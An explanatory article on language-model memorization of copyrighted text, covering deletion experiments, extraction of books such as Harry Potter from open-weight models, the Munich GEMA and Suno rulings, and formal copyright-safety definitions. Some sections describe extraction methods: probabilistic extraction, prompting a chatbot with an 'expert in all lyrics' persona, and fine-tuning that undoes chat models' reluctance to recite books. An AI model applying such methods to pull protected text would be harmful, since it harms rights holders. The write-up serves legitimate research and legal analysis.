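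A model's failure to complete a text is weak evidence that the text was not in its training data. Researchers had found that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math, reproduced more than half of the MATH-500 problems exactly. But two models that other developers had fine-tuned from models of this type could reproduce almost no more of the benchmark than other model families could guess. Further training may have suppressed the models' ability to recite the problems without removing what they had learned from them.

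### Deleting the text and training again

The deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues, described at the start, is the most direct test of the claim about verbatim output. The table adds two intermediate levels of deletion for the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

| Passages deleted from the training data | Training data left | Sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the 50-token sequence | 99.95% | 40.1% |
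| Any passage sharing 20 consecutive tokens with a sequence | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Any passage sharing 10 | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Any passage sharing 5 | 69.1% | 1.1% |

The results were similar for models of other sizes, except that the smallest still completed 48 per cent of the sequences after exact deletion.

The new models were trained without the exact sequences, so the null hypothesis is true of them. For these sequences, a test that treats a 25-token completion as proof that the text was in the training data would therefore have had an average false positive rate of about 40 per cent. This seems to refute the claim that verbatim output needs no control, but the causes of the false positives make the result less damaging to that claim.

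Near-duplicates explain much of the 40 per cent. One of the sequences was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The deletion removed the exact wording, but the training data still contained versions with different capitals or a few words left out. Many other sequences came from templates. A genealogy website used the same paragraph for every surname, so the model could learn the paragraph from one family's page and complete another's.

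Once the researchers also deleted passages with 20 tokens in common, the model relied on shorter overlaps. For example, advertisements for an essay-writing service inserted the essay's title repeatedly into stock sentences, so two of them might share no run of 20 tokens but together contain enough for the model to complete a third. In other cases the prompt contained the answer, as on pages that gave the title of a slide presentation and then repeated it.

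After the strictest deletion, the model could still continue predictable patterns such as the ten times table, alphabetical indexes and lists of dates. It could also continue a list of US presidents with their years in office. No rule generates those names and years, but a model can learn them from other pages that give the same facts in different words.

Few of these sequences meet the condition of being long and hard to predict. Their selection also favoured stock text, because the researchers tested only the first 50 tokens of each document, and web pages often open with headings and standard phrases. The share that a model could still produce after exact copies were deleted from its training data would probably be lower for passages from the middle of a novel. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had produced an original passage without a similar text or a recognizable pattern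 to draw on.

### What "trained without the text" means

Cooper and colleagues think that Liu and colleagues' conclusion is too strong, because a model trained on a near-duplicate has effectively trained on the text, so completing it counts as memorization. By this definition, much of the 40 per cent was correct detection.

The right definition depends on what the owner wants to prove. For a patient whose private letter leaks, the difference between the original and a near-copy hardly matters. A newspaper that accuses a developer of taking articles from its website has to prove more, because the developer may have found the same article on a forum or in another paper that reprinted it. A long, unusual passage is good evidence that the developer trained on that passage or a close copy, but it does not identify the source.

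Developers usually decide whether a text is in their training data by looking for shared runs of characters or tokens. OpenAI looked for 50-character matches when it checked GPT-4's training data for test questions, and Meta looked for eight-token matches for Llama 3. The deletion experiment shows why no single length works. Requiring 50 matching tokens misses a copy with one word changed. When the researchers required only five, they had to delete almost a third of the training data, most of which presumably shared only a common phrase with the sequences. Liu and colleagues also show that someone can deliberately build a training set that shares no long run of words with a text but still leads a model to reproduce it.

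A developer who says a model was trained without a text should therefore explain what it counted as the text and whether it also removed altered copies and quotations. Deleting more is not always better. If the developer of the imagined Harry Potter model also removed every review, summary and fan site, the new model would show what happens when hardly anyone has written about the books, rather than what happens when a company leaves out only the books.

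## Books and song lyrics reproduced word for word

If a model outputs a long passage that is hard to predict, it probably trained on that passage or a close copy. Copyright owners now rely on this inference in court, using passages from novels and popular songs. In dozens of US lawsuits, plaintiffs tend to describe language models as copying machines, while defendants say the models contain only statistical correlations.

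Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested these descriptions one book at a time in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They used 14 models whose parameters anyone can download and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They drew half of the books at random. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who had sued Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

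### The probability of the next 50 tokens

The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model 50 tokens of the book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(t₅₀ | prompt, t₁, …, t₄₉)

Here t₁ to t₅₀ are the book's actual next 50 tokens. At each step the model could sample only from its 40 most likely tokens, so p is zero if the true token is not one of them. This measure is called probabilistic extraction.

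They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000 attempts. If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 90 per cent, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, and the passage counts. At 80 per cent per token, p is about 0.001 per cent, which is too low. The threshold corresponds to an average of 87.1 per cent per token. One of the Llama 1 models gave a probability of 35 per cent to the ending of a well-known sentence about "careless people" in *The Great Gatsby*, so it would take fewer than three attempts on average to produce that ending.

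The researchers then calculated each book's coverage, the share of its text that lies in at least one extracted continuation. Because the passages overlap, each stretch of text has about 20 chances to be counted as covered.

Predictable text can also pass this threshold. To test whether ordinary prose could, the researchers needed text that the models had not trained on.

### Two controls and their exceptions

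The first control used Phi 4, a model that had not been trained on the books. Microsoft trained it on synthetic text, licensed websites and public-domain books, but not on whole books still in copyright. Cooper and colleagues tested it on copyrighted books from Books3, with prompts of up to 800 tokens.

Phi 4 still passed the threshold in a few places. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it could continue the copyright notice, a passage from the King James Bible, a list of page numbers, and speeches by Malcolm X and Barack Obama. In Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it could continue passages that readers had posted repeatedly on the book website Goodreads. It could also continue parts of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, each of which appeared on at least three web pages.

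The second control used four books published in 2025, after all 14 models had come out. The exceptions were similar. The models could continue copyright notices and a verse from the Gospel of Mark that one of the novels quotes. *Careless People*, a memoir about Facebook, opens with the sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, which Llama 3.1 70B continued with a probability of 2.8 per cent. The memoir also quotes Mark Zuckerberg's posts, and an older Llama model continued one about a rocket explosion with a probability of 13.5 per cent.

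Text that was new in these books fell far below the threshold. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B on about 62,000 passages from the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice, the most likely continuation had a probability on the order of 1 in 10 quadrillion, an average of about 50 per cent per token. That is so far below the threshold of 87 per cent per token that the exact threshold hardly matters for prose like this.

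Cooper and colleagues regard nearly all the exceptions as real memorization from other sources, and they discount the page numbers because they are a predictable list. They arrived at this interpretation after seeing the results, which makes the first control less strict than it looks. They also had no proof that Phi 4 had trained on the web pages they found. But almost all of the same passages were extractable from every other model they tested, as one would expect of widely copied text.

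The controls therefore show that a model is very unlikely to reproduce 50 tokens of distinctive prose by chance, but not that it learned them from the book itself.

In the second control, longer prompts did not make the new novel extractable. For *Beloved*, which was in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, they raised coverage from about 12.5 per cent with 50 tokens to nearly 80 per cent with 800. The control also answers an objection by the economist Tyler Cowen, who compared language models to a toothpick. One could "find" today's newspaper in a toothpick by measuring it exactly enough, so perhaps a long enough prompt could draw any text from a model.

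### Most books barely, a few almost whole

Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, as far as this method could detect. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, could continue only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3. Its coverage was below 2 per cent for most of the 200 books, but about 96 per cent for the first *Harry Potter* book, and it had memorized George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely.

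The next table shows how much of each of two books three models would reproduce at stricter thresholds. All three models were trained on both books.

| Model | Book | At least 1 try in 100 | At least 1 in 10 | At least 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
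| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Comparing models on the same book gives further evidence that predictable prose does not explain the reproduction. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced 49.1 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, whereas Qwen 2.5 72B reproduced 5.8 per cent and DeepSeek V1 67B 3.9 per cent. If the prose were easy to guess, all good models of similar size should continue it about equally well. The comparison does not show why the models differ, but their developers may have used different books, repeated them a different number of times or trained for longer.

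Each 50-token test gives the model a piece of the real book, which might contain clues to what follows. The researchers removed most of this help in a final experiment with *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of the first chapter and had it continue from its own output, without random sampling. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, they inserted the next chapter's heading. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Neither coincidence nor the prompt can explain this result. The researchers regard the book as an extreme case.

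The results cause problems for both sides in the lawsuits. Cooper and colleagues argue that Llama 3.1 70B may legally be a derivative work of the few books it has memorized, which would make each download of the model a potential infringement. But Richard Kadrey was a named plaintiff against Meta, and no model covered as much as 0.4 per cent of his book *Sandman Slim* at the thresholds in the table. The researchers conclude that class actions, which treat many authors' claims together, are a poor fit for claims about memorization.

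All of these tests used models that continue a text. They do not measure what a chatbot will reproduce when someone asks it a question, or what a model will reproduce after further fine-tuning.

### The songs in the Munich cases

The first major German case concerned a chatbot. GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and three songs by the children's songwriter Rolf Zuckowski. On 11 November 2025, Munich Regional Court I decided mostly in GEMA's favour. The court dismissed a further claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters had violated their personality rights, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

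The published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records as a fact that OpenAI's training data contained the lyrics, so GEMA did not need a membership test. It had to show that the models had memorized the lyrics, and its lawyers did this by asking for a song's lyrics by title, then for the chorus and the verses. The chatbot answered without searching the web. For some of the tests, the lawyers set up versions of the chatbot with web search turned off and instructions describing it as an expert that knew all song lyrics. These instructions encouraged the chatbot to answer but contained none of the lyrics.

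The court compared the chatbot's altered versions of the songs with the originals and concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics. According to PwC's *LG München*, a summary of the ruling, the judges ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex. They held that the memorized lyrics were copies under German law, even though they were spread across the model's parameters and not stored in an identifiable separate file. They also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. A user who provokes an output may become responsible for it, but the judges did not consider such simple questions a provocation.

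On 31 July 2026, the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, a US company whose model generates songs from short descriptions. The court compared six songs with music the model had generated. n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) names "Atemlos", "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young" among the songs at issue and reports the allegation that the generated versions were hardly distinguishable from the originals.

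The court found infringement in the training, the model itself, the offering of the model to the public and the outputs, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains a recognizable copy. It also considered academic research on extracting training data.

### Whether length and complexity are enough

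The exact-match formula in the previous section does not apply directly to the OpenAI case, because the chatbot altered the lyrics and many slightly different outputs would have counted as a match. But this makes little difference for a whole lyric. Suppose five tokens are plausible at each point of a 100-token lyric. The lyric then has about 8 × 10⁶⁹ possible forms. About 80 billion of them differ from the original in at most five tokens, so the chance of producing one of these is about 1 in 10⁵⁹.

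Lyrics also contain repetition, so their length overstates how much a model has to guess. If a 20-token chorus occurs three times in a 100-token lyric, only 60 of the tokens are new. Rhyme and metre also narrow the choice of words. But even if each of the 60 new tokens has only two plausible choices and up to five changes are allowed, the chance of a match is about 1 in 200 billion, so the judges were right to exclude coincidence for a full lyric.

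The length and complexity of the lyrics ruled out coincidence, but the court's conclusion also depends on ruling out sources other than training. The chatbot had not searched the web, and the questions gave it little more than a title. Since the lyrics were in the training data, training was the only plausible source left.

The court noted that a model may reproduce a text because many websites contain it. It did not matter which web page the models had learned a song from, because GEMA's claim concerned the song and every such page had a copy of the lyrics.

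The court prohibited OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics "in whole or in part" without permission, but a short excerpt is much weaker evidence of memorization than a long one. A line such as "I will always love you" is common in songs, and a model could write it without having memorized any particular song.

A control would help with such cases and take little work. GEMA could ask the same questions about songs that came out after the model's training. The model would have to refuse or invent the lyrics, and the overlap between invented and real lyrics would show how much overlap to expect by chance. Cooper and colleagues criticize early studies of copyrighted text for leaving out such controls, because overlap is hard to interpret without them.

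Music needs such a control more than full lyrics do. Many pop songs use the same few chord sequences, and two composers can independently write similar melodies. Deciding whether two pieces of music match also takes judgement, whereas anyone can check whether two texts are identical. An evaluator would need to know how many tracks someone generated before finding a close one, and what the prompt contained, since including the song's lyrics, for example, would already suggest much of the rhythm. The best baseline would be the same prompts given to a similar model that had not trained on the songs.

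### The English ruling and the appeals

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in England found that an image generator did not store the works it had trained on. In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), the picture agency Getty Images argued, among other things, that Stability AI's model, Stable Diffusion, was an infringing copy of its photographs and that Stability had brought this copy into the United Kingdom. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument. She found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025) and described its parameters as purely the product of patterns and features learned during training.

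The Freelance writes that the Suno ruling directly contradicted this one, but much of the contrast comes from differences in the evidence. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the parties agreed that the model's parameters stored no visual information from the training images. The English judge therefore did not have to decide whether the model had memorized any of its training data, which was the central factual dispute in Munich.

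The ruling is therefore weak evidence about models in general. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter* from a few words, and the rest of the text must come from its parameters. A claimant with evidence like that would present an English court with different facts. The court would still have to decide whether parameters count as a copy when people can perceive the work only through the model's output, a legal question the Munich judges settled in GEMA's favour.

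All three rulings may still change. HLC's case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists that case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The Suno ruling is not final either. Popple and Acton (2026) report that Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

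The European Union's highest court may also influence the German cases. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Munich judges' OpenAI ruling referred to a pending Hungarian case that should clarify some questions of interpretation. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU court suggested that Google could be liable for copyright-infringing answers from its Gemini model, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

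### A model without access to the work

US copyright law already contains a kind of counterfactual. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Someone who writes a similar song without knowing the original has not infringed. A model would have no access to a song if it were trained without it.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak turned this idea into a mathematical definition, near access-freeness, in 2023. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, explains the definition and its weaknesses. It compares the real model with a "safe" model trained without access to a particular copyrighted work. The real model is near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y:

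P(real model answers x with y) ≤ 2^k × P(safe model answers x with y)

A smaller k means a stricter limit. Suppose the safe model would produce something similar to a song once in a billion answers. If k is 10, the real model does so at most about once in a million answers.

Developers can build such a model from two others. They divide the training data so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every possible output, they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescale the results to sum to one. Suppose only the first model trained on a song, and it gives the lyrics a probability of 0.5, while the second gives them one in a billion. If the smaller probabilities for all outputs add up to 0.25, rescaling multiplies each by four, so the lyrics end up with a probability of four in a billion.

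This protection can fail completely. Suppose a prompt describes the song's subject so precisely that the first model always outputs the lyrics, while the second spreads its probability evenly over a billion texts, including the lyrics. The lyrics are then the only output that both models could produce, so rescaling raises their probability from one in a billion to 1. The inequality still holds, but k is about 30, which is too large to limit anything. Cohen proves that a model built by this method can reproduce a training text word for word from a prompt that contains only the text's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

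The limit also applies to each answer separately. Cohen shows that a near access-free model can reveal a little of its training data in every answer, so a user who knows nothing about the data can recover a whole work from a fixed series of prompts. In experiments by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, an attacker with repeated access to a model could reliably get it to produce infringing outputs. Cohen considers this good but not conclusive evidence against the method, because their version of the method differed from the original.

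Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object to the legal reasoning. If a defendant copied a work from the plaintiff, it is no defence that the defendant would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. A safe model that can reproduce a song's lyrics because they were also on another website is therefore a poor baseline.

### Cohen's clean room

Cohen's own definition compares everything a user does with one model to everything they do with another, rather than comparing one answer at a time. The name comes from clean-room design, in which engineers build a product without access to the original they might copy. To create the clean room for a song, the developer would remove the song and everything derived from it from the training data, then train a second model in the same way. The user may still know the song's ideas.

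The definition has two probabilities, β and κ (the Greek letters beta and kappa). A training method is (κ, β)-clean if the following holds for every user:

if P(user copies in the clean room) ≤ β, then P(user copies with the real model) ≤ κ

Copying means producing something substantially similar to the protected work. Suppose a songwriter has never heard "Tin Harbour", an invented song, and the training method is clean with β at 1 in 100,000 and κ at 1 in 1,000.

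| What the user does | Chance of copying in the clean room | Chance with the real model |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for one song about a harbour in winter | 1 in a million | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| Asks for 100,000 such songs and publishes them all | About 1 in 10 | No guarantee |
| Pastes in the lyrics of "Tin Harbour" and asks for small changes | Almost certain | No guarantee |

The first user is what Cohen calls blameless. The third caused the copying and would have done so with any model. The second has made so many attempts that even a model with no access to the song might eventually produce something similar. Because β covers all of a user's prompts together, a careful user can stay below it by using the model less.

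A fourth user might ask for the lyrics of "Tin Harbour" by title. The clean-room model has never seen them, so this user's chance of copying there is also tiny and the limit of 1 in 1,000 applies. The definition depends on what a user's behaviour would lead to, not on what the user intends. GEMA's lawyers wanted the chatbot to reproduce the songs, but their questions alone would hardly have led a clean-room model to do so. The Munich judges similarly held OpenAI, not the person asking, responsible for the outputs.

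Cohen proves that training with differential privacy satisfies the definition if the data is a "golden dataset", meaning it has been deduplicated for copyright. If a song affects only one training item, ε is 1 and δ is negligible, then a 1 in 100,000 chance of copying in the clean room can rise to at most 2.7 in 100,000 with the real model. The limit weakens with each additional item that contains the song, as it does for a phone number that appears in several records, so there would be no useful limit for lyrics on hundreds of websites.

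Deduplication is also the main practical obstacle. Cohen leaves the legal meanings of similarity and ideas open, but a developer would have to decide which items derive from which work, including translations, cover versions and parodies. Cohen accepts that it is unrealistic to clean enough data this way to pretrain a large model, but thinks it may be feasible in some narrower settings.

Users can't measure their own chance of copying in the clean room, because nobody has trained the clean-room model. They have to judge whether their prompts would be likely to produce a copy there. Even a user who judges correctly may be liable, since US law generally does not require intent for copyright infringement. Cohen does not present the definition as a legal defence, but does propose a policy for when a developer should cover a user's losses.

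The guarantee also describes a training method before the model has produced anything, so it cannot show whether a particular output was copied. A model that meets the guarantee may still produce a protected song in rare cases. A court considering a disputed lyric would still have to compare it with the original and ask how else the model could have produced it.

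## Fine-tuning on one novelist and reproducing others

The nearly exact copy of *Harry Potter* came from a base model, but most people use chat models. Developers make a chat model by training a base model further to respond to requests and decline some of them. Chat models seldom recite whole pages of a novel, and developers have cited this in court as a protection for authors.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning undoes that protection. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to write prose from plot summaries, then gave them summaries of passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. For 30 test books, they fine-tuned the models on the same author's other works. For another 51, by 32 authors, they used only books by Haruki Murakami. After training on Murakami, GPT-4o produced 467 consecutive words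 of Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games*.

Murakami's books do not contain Collins's sentences, and no model would write 467 identical words by chance, so GPT-4o must have learned them before the fine-tuning. For many other books, the longest matches are much shorter. The study's headline claim, that models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book, comes from a measure that adds up matches as short as five words. That measure needs controls to show how much of the total is memorized text.

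### How the study measures coverage

The researchers call their measure book memorization coverage. They split a book into passages and have the model write each one 100 times from its summary. They compare every output with the whole book and mark each run of five or more words that appears in both. Within those runs, they unmark any stretch of five or more words that also appears in the prompt, then drop any remaining piece shorter than five words. Coverage is the share of the book's words that remain marked.

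Suppose a book contains the sentence "The heron stood on the ice until the ferry bell rang twice." One output includes "a heron stood on the ice all morning" and another includes "nobody spoke until the ferry bell rang again". Each output shares only five consecutive words with the sentence, but together they cover 10 of its 12 words, so coverage is 83 per cent.

High coverage can therefore occur without any long quotation, as some of the study's results show.

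| Book and fine-tuned model | Coverage | Longest run in one output | Runs of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Handmaid's Tale*, GPT-4o | 72.3% | 425 words | 551 |
| *The Love Hypothesis*, GPT-4o | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*, DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.8% | 406 words | 49 |
| *Human Acts*, GPT-4o | 25.4% | 15 words | 0 |

The 406 consecutive words from Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem* are much better evidence of memorization than the higher coverage of *The Love Hypothesis*.

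### What each comparison rules out

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered 7.36 per cent of the 81 books on average and never produced more than 26 consecutive words. The fine-tuned models averaged 35.24 per cent when the test book was by the author they had trained on and 48.54 per cent when it was by someone else, probably because the second group included many bestsellers. The summaries alone can't explain the increase, since GPT-4o had them before fine-tuning too. But fine-tuning may also have made the models write more like novelists and so use more of a novelist's stock phrases. Because of the cost, the researchers ran this baseline in full only for GPT-4o, but they report that the other two models behaved the same way in a preliminary test.

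The researchers used two controls to estimate how many matches to expect by chance. Coverage averaged 0.90 per cent when they compared pairs of unrelated books directly, and 11.10 per cent when they compared a book with the fine-tuned models' outputs for an unrelated book. The outputs contain about 100 times as much text as a book, so accidental matches are far more likely.

The second figure is higher than the 7.36 per cent that the chat model scored without fine-tuning when given summaries of the right book, so some of the apparent gain from fine-tuning must come from a more novelistic style. Chance explains much less than the averages of 35 and 49 per cent, but 11.10 per cent is probably too low a floor, because the outputs for an unrelated book were generated without the right book's names or events.

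The researchers also tested whether Murakami was a special case, using five random pairs of a training author and a test author. Coverage was almost the same as after training on Murakami, with a correlation of 0.98 and an average difference of 3 per cent. The length and number of the long runs varied more, by 15 to 21 per cent. The amount a model reproduced depended mainly on the test book, so a special link between Murakami and the other authors cannot explain the results.

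Models fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels reproduced about as much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as models fine-tuned on Murakami did. Woolf died in 1941, 44 years before Atwood published the novel, so the fine-tuning data is even more clearly not the source of the reproduced text. A company that checked its customers' fine-tuning data for copyrighted text would have found none in Woolf's novels.

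For the last control, the researchers replaced the novels with 5,736 short stories written by a language model. If learning to expand summaries were enough to cause reproduction, these stories should have worked as well as novels, but they led to much less reproduction. The figures for the stories in the next table come from *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, a critique by Cooper (2026), who led the earlier study of 200 books. All are for *The Handmaid's Tale*, and brackets show the longest run in a single output.

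| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% (18 words) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Synthetic stories | 19.4% (18 words) | 28.2% (64 words) | 20.3% (90 words) |
| Murakami's books | 72.3% (425 words) | 70.8% (326 words) | 50.6% (244 words) |

The researchers explain this result by noting that Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' pretraining data, while the synthetic stories were not. Training again on familiar text may reactivate the models' memory of other text from pretraining. In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that the task brings out what the models had memorized "rather than teaching new content".

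The synthetic stories are weak evidence for the part of this explanation about pretraining overlap. The researchers tested them on only one book, and the stories differ from the novels in style as well as in overlap. A model that has learned to write like a machine-written short story may be less likely to produce Atwood's prose because of the difference in style alone. Fine-tuning on literary novels published after the models were trained would help separate the two causes. If those novels worked as well as Woolf's, overlap would not be necessary.

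After fine-tuning on unrelated synthetic stories, Gemini and DeepSeek also recited runs of 64 and 90 words from Atwood's novel, which are too long to be coincidences. Without figures for these two models before fine-tuning, it is unclear whether training on the stories caused this or the chat models would have produced the passages anyway.

These doubts are about why novels work better than synthetic stories. They don't affect the conclusion that the long passages came from earlier training, because none of the fine-tuning sets contained the test books.

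### The chat model and the base model as baselines

OpenAI and Google have not released the base models behind GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders can't test what these models would have reproduced before chat training. Meta has released the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 405B, and Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues compared both with a fine-tuned version.

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage |
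|---|---|
| Base model | 92.0% |
| Chat version | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| Fine-tuned version | 49.7% to 80.3% |

Fine-tuning seems to add at least 25 percentage points of coverage over the chat version, and perhaps as many as 70. It adds nothing over the base model, whose coverage is about 12 points higher than the highest fine-tuned result.

This suggests that fine-tuning elicited text the model had already learned. The base model could produce the text, so its parameters held it before the fine-tuning on novels. Chat training then made the text hard to obtain, but it cannot have erased everything the fine-tuned version later produced, because the fine-tuning data did not contain the books and so could not have restored their sentences. Fine-tuning on novels partly reversed the effect of chat training.

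The gap between 80.3 and 92.0 per cent is harder to interpret. Base models continue text and chat models respond to requests, so comparing them can involve changing the prompt as well as the parameters. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much text chat training erased. We also shouldn't expect 92 per cent for every book, since the smaller Llama 3.1 70B had almost entirely memorized only a few of the books that Cooper and colleagues tested.

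Chat training can also make ordinary facts harder for a model to recall. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes an entry in a contest where a language model must list every correct answer to a factual query, such as a person's place of death, without searching. A base model scored 0.6836, and its chat version scored 0.5681. Khalil and Mourad attribute the lower score to the chat version's parameters rather than to their prompts. The gap is much smaller than the one for the books, perhaps because developers do not train chat models to withhold such facts.

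In the invented clinic, the model before fine-tuning was a base model, which was the only possible baseline for the whole fine-tuning set. When a developer has first trained the base model into a chat model, "before fine-tuning" can mean either one, and the right baseline depends on the decision being made. A company that sells access to a chat model and is considering a fine-tuning service should compare with the chat model. Its customers can't use the base model, so fine-tuning lets them get text they couldn't get before. If anyone can download the base model, as with Llama, fine-tuning adds little to what a determined copyist could already do.

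An author who wants to know whether a model has memorized a book needs the highest result from any version of the model, after allowing for chance. A low result from the chat version may mean only that the text is hard to extract.

For someone who wants to read the book, the relevant alternative is buying it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that the outputs could substitute for the originals, which would matter to the developers' fair use defence. Cooper replies that the matches are scattered through other text and possibly out of order, and that people need the original to write the summaries and to pick out the matches. Cooper also estimates that GPT-4o's outputs for the 81 books cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book.

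### How much of the coverage is memorized text

Researchers usually call a match extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words, whereas coverage counts runs of five words. Cooper accepts the study's long runs as genuine and finds it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal large amounts of memorized text, but rejects coverage as a measure of it. Cooper points out that the study did not report match lengths, so readers cannot tell how much of any coverage figure comes from short matches. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20 and 51 per cent even though no output repeated more than 20 consecutive words of the passage that the summary described.

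The measure makes this worse by pooling matches across outputs. If one output in 30,000 contains a five-word phrase that occurs six times in the book, all six occurrences count as covered.

Cooper also objects that the summaries may reveal the wording, because they follow the order of events and often keep some of the original words. If a summary mentions a heron standing on the ice, a capable model may well write "heron stood on the ice" without having seen the book. The researchers' correction would not remove this match, because the summary does not contain those five words in a row.

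The synthetic stories give a rough idea of how much this could matter. After training on them, GPT-4o covered 19.4 per cent of *The Handmaid's Tale*, but its longest run was 18 words, the same as before any fine-tuning. If most of that coverage was guesswork helped by the summaries, the chance floor is closer to 19 per cent than to 11. The 72.3 per cent that GPT-4o reached after training on Murakami would still be far above that floor, but its 19.6 per cent for Ian McEwan's *On Chesil Beach* would be barely above it, if the floor is similar for both books.

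The November 2026 version of the study, which appeared after Cooper's critique, includes a test of whether the summaries explain the results. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues correlated measures of the overlap between each summary and its passage, including shared words and names, with the length of the longest match. All the correlations were below 0.1. This is good evidence that the summaries did not produce the long runs, but it is little help with the short ones, because the test uses only the longest match for each passage.

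The models also reproduced passages that the summary did not describe. These made up 39.9 per cent of the runs longer than 20 words for GPT-4o, compared with 21.1 per cent for Gemini and 14.3 per cent for DeepSeek. For example, DeepSeek received a summary of a debate about dignity in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* and recited a later passage about butlers who wear their professionalism like a suit. A summary of one passage can't supply the exact words of another, so these long runs are strong evidence of memorization.

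Agreement between the models is weaker evidence of shared training data than it looks. Books with high coverage in one model had high coverage in the others, with correlations of at least 0.90, and the models mostly covered the same words. The researchers take this as a sign that the developers used much the same training data. But all three models worked from the same summaries, and a phrase that is easy for one model to guess is usually easy for the others, so they would probably agree to some extent even on a book that none of them had seen. The researchers compared the overlap with randomly shuffled word positions, which does not account for the shared summaries or the easily guessed phrases.

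Unlike the earlier study of 200 books, this one has no control test on books published after the models were trained. Cooper suggests running the whole procedure on such books, with the same fine-tuning and kind of summaries. Subtracting the resulting coverage would give a fairer estimate of memorization. The most direct counterfactual would be a model pretrained without the test books and then fine-tuned in the same way, but nobody trained one. Fine-tuning on Woolf's novels or the synthetic stories does not fill this gap, because it leaves the pretraining data unchanged.

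### Searching the web for the passages

When a model has certainly memorized a passage, it may have learned it from a complete copy of the book or from excerpts on websites. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues took the 50 longest runs of extracted text from each book and searched for them in two public collections of web text, with 3.71 and 4.51 trillion tokens. On average, an exact search failed to find 61 per cent of a book's runs. When the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation, the figure fell to 26 per cent. Many web copies differed from the extracted text only in details such as the shape of the quotation marks.

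About 13 per cent of the runs longer than 150 words were still missing after this change. Some of the missing text was in the collection in a slightly different form. For example, a website in the collection had reproduced a passage from Veronica Roth's *Divergent*, but the search missed it because stray formatting interrupted the text.

Most of the longest passages were therefore available on ordinary web pages. The models also reproduced more of a book when it had more Goodreads ratings (rank correlation 0.70), as one would expect if online quotations and copies had contributed.

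The researchers doubt that scattered excerpts could explain hundreds of exact consecutive words. They also found 80 of the 81 books in at least one of two pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis. They consider this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models trained on complete pirated copies. Some models plausibly trained on complete copies, but the researchers can't tell from this search whether those copies were pirated. A developer that bought and scanned the books could have ended up with the same model. The missing passages may also have been on web pages outside the two collections, and the collections are not a record of what OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek used.

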